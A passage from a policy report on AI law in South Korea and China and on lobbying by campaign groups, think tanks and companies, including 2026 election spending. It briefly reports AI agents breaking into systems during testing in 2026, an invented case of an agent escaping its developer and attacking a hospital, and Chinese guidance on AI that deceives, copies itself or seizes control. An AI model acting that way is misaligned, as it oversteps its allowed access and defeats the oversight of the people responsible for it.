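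Business groups still wanted lighter regulation. On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries requested 19 changes to the Act, one of them because AI that a company uses only internally faces the same rules as services for customers, Park Dong-hae reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). That complaint is sensible for an office assistant, but an internal-use exemption for the most powerful systems would cover the situation in which the 2026 break-ins occurred. A week later Ha promised to align other ministries' AI laws with the Basic Act, so that companies could predict the rules and citizens could feel safe, according to Jo Byeori's *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026).

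By December 2026, South Korean law addressed catastrophic risk through Article 32 of the Act, which may not yet apply to any system. The safety institute worked on loss of control, but the Act did not mention it. The Act's rules on high-impact AI cover bias in areas such as hiring and lending, but companies only have to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights. Privacy still falls mainly under the older data protection law. Concern for competitiveness shaped most of the Act and led lawmakers to give companies a year without fines.

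## Party documents and standards in place of a statute: China

China has no general AI law, although its government first planned one in 2023. Since that year, its leaders have called for AI to stay under human control, and a national standards committee has published guidance on AI that might try to seize control from people. These warnings appear in speeches, plans and voluntary standards, while the binding rules deal mostly with political content, personal data, discrimination and fraud.

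### Who decides before the legislature votes

In China, most of the argument over a law is finished before a draft reaches the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, whereas in Washington or Seoul the public argument usually starts when a member files a bill. Party leaders give direction through Central Committee decisions and at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Each spring the State Council lists the laws it wants to prepare. Law professors publish model drafts, which are not binding on officials. A cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 turns general aims into technical tests.

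Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that ministries should first write small, fast rules for concrete problems, and that legislators should pass a unified law later, when the time is right. He thought the right time would depend on how well lawmakers understood the technology's development, its practical uses and the existing rules. Like Rishi Sunak's argument in 2023, this could justify waiting indefinitely, but Chinese regulators at least wrote binding rules for public chatbots in the meantime.

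The Supreme People's Court also published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, which the Beijing News, in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), presented as a stopgap until there is a dedicated law. The opinion covers deepfakes, price discrimination, assisted driving and training data. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), a victim of software-based generative AI must show that the provider was at fault, but the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. This higher duty matters for AI agents, though a court can apply it only after somebody has suffered harm.

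Provinces and cities are also drafting their own AI regulations. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) described these efforts as exploratory work toward more forward-looking national rules on AI safety.

On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's national legislature ratified the agreement that sets up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature has not yet voted on a general AI law.

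### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose how to render it in English. In Xinhua's English text of the July 2026 speech *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) wants AI to be "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, Chinese reporters could hardly convey the change without quoting the English.

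The double meaning lets officials put very different dangers under one heading. The national standard for generative AI services, which TC260 prepared and the government issued in April 2025, lists 31 "security" risks that developers should test for, none of which is loss of control. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. Nine concern discrimination, five unfair commercial practices, seven individual rights such as privacy, and two the reliability of services in sensitive fields.

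For the tests, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. Regulators could easily add questions about pathogens, but they could not use this method to catch an agent that breaks out of its test environment, because the tests cover a model's answers but not its actions.

An earlier guide from the same committee, published in February 2024, had also asked developers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks. Chinese developers therefore have a measurable duty on political content and only a general request to watch for catastrophic risks. The term *anquan* covers both.

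The word *anquan* can even support a case for lighter regulation. In the state broadcaster CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained the Supreme People's Court's opinion. He said the most disputed question during drafting was whether rules would hold back technology and industry, and argued that failing to develop is itself the greatest lack of *anquan*. In English, this sounds odd if *anquan* is translated as "safety" but ordinary if it is translated as "national security", since a country that falls behind is easier to threaten.

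### A general law, planned and postponed

The State Council's AI development plan of 2017 treated AI mainly as a source of economic and national strength. It also called for China to have a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan* (safety and security). Officials mostly met that target with ministerial measures and standards.

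The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included a draft AI law that the council was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. The 2024 plan repeated the item, but the 2025 plan dropped it without explanation and referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. Officials may have seen less need for a strict law, and more risk in one, after DeepSeek's cheap and powerful model gave China's industry confidence and the Trump administration repealed Joe Biden's AI order. That is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that ministries could not agree on a text.

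The State Council and the Standing Committee both released their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May. According to Legal Daily, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development, which was stronger wording than the year before. The Standing Committee was more cautious, asking the responsible bodies to hurry their research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, had spoken only of speeding up research on AI legislation.

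The strongest promises since then have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner. Its spokesman said on 31 July that it would speed up the AI Law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, on separate rules for data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Such standards could cover models still being tested, which is the stage when the break-ins of 2026 happened. But Wang mentioned no particular danger, and the NDRC's main job is economic development.

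Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years fit that emphasis. He wants lawmakers to let data and computing power flow more freely, give the existing registration and assessment rules higher legal rank, clarify who is liable for harm, and link Chinese law to global governance. He also asks for protection against privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination, but his list does not include uncontrollable AI. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) opened with OpenAI's decision in August to slow down because of growing risks, then named data security, privacy, bias, national security and social stability as the problems for Chinese law. It reported a rough consensus among scholars against trying to write one comprehensive law in a single step.

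### Two drafts from scholars

Two drafts written by scholars, not the government, show more clearly than any official text what a Chinese AI law might contain. A group under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. A group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published another draft in March 2024.

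Zhou's group built its draft around a "negative list", drawn up by the government, of AI products and services that might harm national security, the public interest or people's basic rights. Anyone who wanted to develop or offer something on the list would need a licence, and everything else would need only registration. A national AI office would run the system. Because officials could refuse permission before development began, the draft is closer to the licensing that Sam Altman proposed to US senators in 2023 than to anything Congress has seriously considered since. Its effect on catastrophic risk would depend on what officials put on the list, which could include or omit models with dangerous biological knowledge.

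The same draft would also require developers of foundation models to help the businesses that use their models manage risks, set up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish regular reports on their social responsibility. Chinese data protection law already places similar duties on the largest internet platforms. These duties address the power of companies more than the danger of models, and none of them depends on finding that a model has a dangerous ability.

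Zhang's group used the term "critical AI" instead. It would cover systems in critical infrastructure, systems that strongly affect people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above set levels of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or use. This category combines the EU's high-risk uses with its compute threshold. Developers of critical AI would have to assess risks regularly, report incidents and meet stricter safety requirements, but would not need a licence for every product on a list. The group also gave much more space to industry, with chapters on developing AI and on the rights of users, and proposed lighter liability for open-source developers.

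| | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group | Zhang Linghan's group |
|---|---|---|
| First published | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Stricter category | Products and services on a negative list | Critical AI |
| Main control | Licence before development or sale | Risk assessment, reporting and safety duties |
| General-purpose models | Extra duties for foundation model developers | Critical AI once they pass a set scale |

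Both groups gave regulators a way to reach the most capable models regardless of their use, which the EU's 2021 proposal lacked. Zhang's test would be easier to apply before a model goes on sale, because officials can measure computation during training. Zhou's licence would give officials more power if they chose to use it.

The newest draft, which Zhejiang University's law school and its partners published in October 2026, is more favourable to companies. Scholars interviewed about it said it would protect users' rights and also respond to firms' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small businesses, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026).

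### How the chatbot rules changed in 2023

China's most important binding AI rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023. Seven agencies, including the NDRC, issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. Both texts are public, so the changes are visible, but there is no record of who asked for each one.

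| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Security assessment before launch | Every provider of a public service | Only services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
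| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model within three months | Remove the content, improve the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real names | Clause removed, though the Cybersecurity Law still applies |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | Penalties under existing laws |

Almost all of these changes favoured companies, and competitiveness clearly shaped the final text. No developer could have guaranteed that a language model would always be accurate, so the original clause on truth would have made nearly every chatbot illegal. The agencies also added articles that encourage innovation and the sharing of computing power.

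The agencies kept the requirement to uphold core socialist values, the ban on content that threatens state power or national unity, and the duties to avoid discrimination and respect privacy. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes the aims as social stability and national security alongside data protection. The test for a security assessment reflects the same priority, since it covers services that can influence public opinion. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent does not need an assessment if it cannot reach a mass audience.

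The exemption for models that nobody outside the company can use helped researchers but left a gap that matters for loss of control. If the invented company from the American example were Chinese and its agent broke into a hospital during testing, the Interim Measures would not apply, because the company had not yet released the model to the public. Rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, would probably require the hospital to alert the authorities within hours. The developer might also have to report, as the operator of the network from which the attack came. But no binding Chinese rule would require the developer to explain why its agent had escaped.

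### Catastrophe in guidance and emergency plans

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road programme, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The text called for AI to always remain under human control and warned that terrorists and criminal groups might misuse it. It also condemned technological monopolies and exclusive blocs, apparently in criticism of the United States.

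The party took up the subject in a domestic document in July 2024. In the decision of its third plenum, a meeting that sets economic and political reforms for years ahead, the Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity. A separate call for better management of generative AI appears in the part on culture and the internet. The drafters therefore distinguished between AI as a danger to the public and AI as a source of unwelcome content. They used *anquan* for the first, though regulators often use the word for both.

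TC260 then published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the framework separated risks inherent in AI from those that arise from its use, and divided the second group into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Loss of control came last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The committee wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The framework also discussed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

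This went further than anything in the AI Act's articles, or in any official American text of the time that placed duties on developers. But TC260 offered few measures against the danger it had described, and the framework is voluntary.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, gave loss of control more prominence. According to Zhang and colleagues, the committee added preventing loss of control to its governance principles and called for more agreement on tackling the danger together. It also introduced a method for grading risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence, and added a third group of risks, for wider effects on society.

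China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring by the public. In April Xi told a Politburo study session that China should establish technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. TC260's guide for generative AI emergencies, finished in September, defines four levels of severity and covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery for providers.

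Zhang and colleagues read the February list as a sign that officials are seriously considering catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster. The list is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it also includes network data security, and most data breaches kill nobody. The ten types of incident in TC260's guide come from a general standard for cybersecurity incidents, so they fit a hacked chatbot better than a model that escapes its developer's control.

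In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the national Cybersecurity Law. The article directs the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. It places no specific duty on developers. In November 2026 the Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law as part of a package of 15 laws. Xinhua did not report whether the change concerned AI.

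In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and to test them with simulated attacks. An updated version in July 2025 also covered misuse in frontier fields. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" at which a developer should restrict further work. The red lines cover hacking, biological threats and loss of control. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skill but has not published the results.

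Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with content and ordinary security, but that the system of assessment and monitoring could support stricter duties later. That seems right, since Chinese regulators already make companies register models and pass an assessment before launch, which no American state does. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks and write safety frameworks like those California requires.

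### Is the concern sincere?

On 17 July 2026, four days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In September, after Anthropic researchers had warned of human extinction, the Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had called for stronger AI security, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), and officials were writing rules to ensure that users still make the decisions when AI agents act for them.

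Some observers see such statements as mostly diplomacy, and parts of Xi's speech support this view. Right after the sentence on human control, he asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls. He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. On the same day, Chinese ministries issued an action plan on international cooperation. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists the plan's eight areas, beginning with data and computing power and ending with governance and ethics. On this reading, human control is a principle that no government can object to, and it helps China present itself as the responsible power while the United States rejects global rules. The lack of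 any binding duty on developers supports this view, since China's statements abroad require nothing of its companies.

Diplomacy explains the domestic documents less well, because few foreigners read China's emergency plans and the Central Committee had no need to mention AI safety in a decision mainly about economic reform. Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest award, and Xue Lan, a senior government adviser on AI governance, also pressed the case by signing an international statement in September 2024 that asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. A ruling party that insists on control over information doesn't need foreign persuasion to dislike a machine that nobody controls. Chinese officials are also wary of American models with strong hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos, ChinaTechNews reported, and that fear is more believable because it is self-interested.

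The evidence best fits the view that Chinese policymakers are concerned about catastrophic AI risk but rank it below growth. They largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That belief gives them a reason to write emergency plans but no reason to slow down. In the same speech Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, according to official figures in China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026). No official has suggested a pause. Cowhig (2026), whose *Preventing AI Doomsday?* collects translated Chinese policy texts, calls talk of AI doomsday a distraction and describes China's leaders as more interested in how AI can serve their political programme.

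Beijing does pay attention to these dangers, though American politicians who cite the race with China as a reason for lighter rules often assume otherwise. So far, that attention has placed little burden on Chinese companies. The general law will be a better test of Beijing's sincerity than any speech. If the law requires developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, and covers models they use only internally, Beijing's concern will look much more sincere. If it mentions human control only as a principle, there will be good reason to doubt that concern.

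By December 2026 China's leaders and standards drafters had named loss of control and AI-assisted weapons as dangers, but only in plans, speeches and voluntary guidance. Binding rules and a national standard covered bias and privacy in chatbots open to the public, and a separate statute protected personal data. Concern about competitiveness softened the 2023 measures and may help explain why the general AI law is still unwritten.

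## Think tanks, campaign groups and company lobbyists

Chinese scholars can publish a model law and wait for officials to borrow from it. In the other four systems, outsiders have to win over particular ministers, legislators or aides. They do this by briefing them, paying for their staff, finding witnesses, drafting clauses and funding election campaigns. These efforts are usually much easier to document than their effects, because when a change that a lobbyist requested appears in a law, the lawmakers may have wanted it anyway or heard the same request from many others.

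### Briefing members of parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has documented its briefings in unusual detail. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their aides between September 2024 and February 2026. ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to sign a public statement mentioning the risk of extinction and calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. MPs and aides who saw the text early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

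By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The count comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, which acknowledges a conflict of interest because its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The paper attributes the signatures to about three full-time staff. It dates the campaign from December 2024, three months after García Martínez began, which makes the campaign look slightly faster than it was.

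Some signatories went further. Lord Fairfax opened his speech of 8 January 2026 by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). In 2018 a Lords committee had called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The change in attitude can't all be credited to ControlAI, because ChatGPT and the companies' own warnings came in between.

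ControlAI had much less access to ministers. The same assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. According to the assessment, ControlAI was mostly targeting backbenchers, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The imbalance still matters because British ministers decide which bills pass. It doesn't prove that companies stopped the promised AI bill, because the meeting records don't show what the companies asked for.

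### Drafting the clause

ControlAI also wrote legislation. In March 2026 it helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel draft an amendment to the cyber security bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It then drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced on 8 September. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), the group worked on the text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and published it the day before Sobel introduced it. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

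Outside groups had a better chance of getting their wording adopted in Brussels in 2022, because the Council and the Parliament both needed text on general-purpose AI, which the Commission had left out. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, proposed a definition and three draft articles. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) does not mention extinction. It bases its case on a model with an anti-Muslim bias, a chatbot that told somebody to commit suicide, and small European firms that would be responsible for American systems they could not inspect. The institute reported that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition in a draft committee opinion.

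That is evidence of a shared position but weak evidence of who persuaded whom. The list of functions in the definition seems to come from the Slovenian presidency's 2021 draft. Other groups wanted the same thing. Ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, signed a letter the institute published that October, as Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records. The AI Now Institute, which works on present harms, published its own brief against exempting these systems, with more than 50 signatories. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico investigation, reported that most people thought the Future of Life Institute had been effective and that Google and Microsoft had lost the argument to it.

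OpenAI privately argued the opposite. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT. Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

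| Who asked | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Outside assessment of every general-purpose system before sale | Not in the Act; the code of practice asks for outside evaluation of the most capable models |
| OpenAI | Drop an amendment that would class generators of realistic text and images as high-risk | The Parliament's June 2023 text left it out |
| OpenAI | Do not class tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions as high-risk | The Parliament exempted systems with no material effect on decisions |
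| Microsoft | No section on general-purpose AI | The Act has a chapter on it |

Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo about OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that European policymakers had requested its views. The result closely matched OpenAI's request, but Microsoft and Google were also lobbying for lighter duties on model developers, so nobody can isolate OpenAI's influence.

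### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

In 2023, the most effective company lobbying came from two small European firms, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral had 22 employees and was a few months old. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who had called for more regulation while in office. He later helped organise the executives' open letter against the Parliament's text. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also counted 12 meetings between the German firm Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In lobby papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha asked governments to regulate applications of AI, not models.

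France, Germany and Italy took that position in their joint paper of November. French and German officials openly linked it to company interests, arguing that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer, as IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported.

Corporate Europe Observatory goes too far in concluding that the companies "captured" the process. The three governments had their own industrial reasons to agree with the start-ups, and they still did not get their main demand, because the final Act puts binding duties on the largest models. Mistral mainly gained lighter treatment, since only GPT-4 crossed the compute threshold at the time. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable". Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral two months after the deal, and Green members of the Parliament asked whether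 Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. The suspicion was reasonable, but it rests mainly on the timing.

### Staff and witnesses in Congress

American law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in congressional offices. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

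Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had policy goals and ties to AI companies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a worldview.

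It is unclear what the fellows changed, though nobody disputes who paid them. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on the senator's licensing plan. The roadmap by Heinrich, Rounds and Young barely mentioned extinction, so if their fellows were there to make it the top priority, they failed. Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.

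Influence is easier to trace when think tank staff testify to lawmakers. In spring 2023 the RAND Corporation, a think tank, received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity risks. In April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, wrote that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later Romney and three colleagues proposed a licence for models that might help with weapons. RAND said its funders cannot influence its findings, and Alstott had marked his plan "not a RAND report". Romney might have reached the same position without Alstott, but the steps from the grant to the senators' proposal are unusually well documented.

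A think tank can also influence laws just by publishing. A July 2023 paper suggested the 10^26 threshold. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and its co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. Joe Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later, and it then spread to American state laws and the Korean decree. Biden's drafters may have arrived at the number independently, though the timing makes that less likely.

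### Campaigners on present harms

In November 2021 more than a hundred European organisations, including EDRi, asked lawmakers to require users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on people's basic rights. The Commission's proposal had no such duty. The Parliament added one in June 2023, and the negotiators kept it for public bodies and some private users, such as banks that score borrowers. Most of this public request survived, so the groups probably influenced the law at least as much as the Future of Life Institute did.

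The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, has had fewer visible results in Britain, where there has been no bill to amend. It argued in 2023 that existing regulators left large parts of the economy uncovered. The parliamentary human rights committee made a similar case in 2026 when it called for a law covering AI from developer to user, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the institute persuaded it.

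### Seoul and Beijing

Former staff of South Korean companies have held senior posts in government. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister who decided how strictly to enforce the AI Basic Act, had headed LG's AI research institute. Ha Jung-woo left Naver, the country's largest internet company, to become the president's senior secretary for AI in June 2025, and by autumn 2026 he was vice-chair of the presidential AI committee. Their careers show that the government understands industry's view well, but not that either man acted on a former employer's instructions. The National Human Rights Commission, the civic groups' best-placed ally, could only recommend changes.

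Foreign groups lobbied too. ITIF, the American think tank that wanted to scrap the Act's compute test, also asked for a grace period before any fines, equal access to state support for larger firms, and an end to compulsory labels on AI-generated content. The ministry kept the compute test and the labels. It granted the grace period, ITIF's one clear success, but Korean companies had asked for the same delay, so ITIF may have had no effect on the decision.

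China has no public register of lobbyists, so researchers have to rely on joint publications to trace influence. Concordia AI wrote its "red lines" framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The alliance that collected 17 developers' safety commitments works closely with a research institute under the industry ministry. These connections give safety researchers a way to reach officials. The connections plausibly helped make loss of control more prominent in the 2025 version of the national standards committee's safety framework, but this is an inference.

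### Money in the 2026 American elections

AI investors and companies spent far more on the American midterms than anyone is known to have spent on drafting legislative clauses. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI rules. NOTUS reported that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

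In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side, a network called Public First. The network's non-profit, Public First Action, opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the non-profit had more than $50 million in cash and that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. The non-profit does not have to name the others.

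Much of the money was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act on catastrophic risk and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the Intercept's analysis of federal filings, puts the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Fortune (2026) reported that "pro-safety" groups spent more in the primaries than "pro-innovation" ones, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million.

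Leading the Future then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the AI groups' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash. The network had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

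In the November midterms, AI groups lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). They won safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

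These results don't settle whether the money influenced legislation. Attacking a legislator who wrote an AI law may discourage others from writing one, and this is hard to detect because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. But there is little sign that Congress was deterred. The three leading proposals of December 2026 would all let states keep stronger laws on catastrophic risk, which is roughly what Public First wanted and Leading the Future opposed. The summer's break-ins probably did more than either network to get those provisions included.

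### Do the safety groups serve the largest companies?

Critics point first to shared money. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licences for advanced AI would entrench existing monopolies, because few companies could meet the conditions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suspects that executives talk about extinction partly to present themselves as the only people able to prevent it. He hedges his claims about their motives because he has no document that proves them.

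Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules on frontier models would burden companies with vast resources but not start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. He is right about small firms, as long as the law sets a high compute threshold. His answer is weaker for a growing competitor about to cross that threshold, which would have to pay for compliance out of far less revenue than OpenAI has.

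The companies' conduct in 2022 and 2023 also fits poorly with the charge that they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI asked Brussels to spare its own products from such rules, and Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". ControlAI's bill would outlaw what several of the leading companies are trying to build. The charge has since become more plausible for Anthropic, which pays for election campaigns, supported a Californian law that largely matched its existing practice, and circulated its own federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. Campaigners who sincerely fear extinction can still be useful to a company whose interests match their aims.

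### Did the companies bury the subject?

The opposite charge is that companies used their access to keep catastrophic risk out of the law. They did have access. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined EU lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. While the code of practice's drafters were working on its list of systemic risks, Meta called their second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

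In the released documents, however, companies argue that somebody else should carry the duty, usually the business that puts a model to a particular use. They rarely argue that catastrophic risk is unreal. In March 2023 OpenAI itself raised a weapons-related danger, when it told Commission officials that it could train its models to refuse to explain how to make dangerous substances. Its chief executive signed the statement on extinction two months later. Loss of control stayed on the code's compulsory list after Meta's complaint, while discrimination came off it.

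Catastrophic risk entered the Act only through the duties on general-purpose models, so the companies' lobbying against those duties could have kept the subject out, whatever the lobbyists intended. If Microsoft had got its way in 2022, the Act would have no chapter on these models for the Commission to rely on as it questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins.

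## Does talk of catastrophe displace bias and privacy?

AI companies could have kept catastrophic risk out of the law by resisting duties on their models. Some critics instead accuse them of talking up extinction to keep lawmakers from dealing with biased software and misused personal data. Others reply that worry about one danger makes people take the rest more seriously. A few scholars blame the race between countries, which they think pushes aside safeguards of every kind.

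### Three accounts

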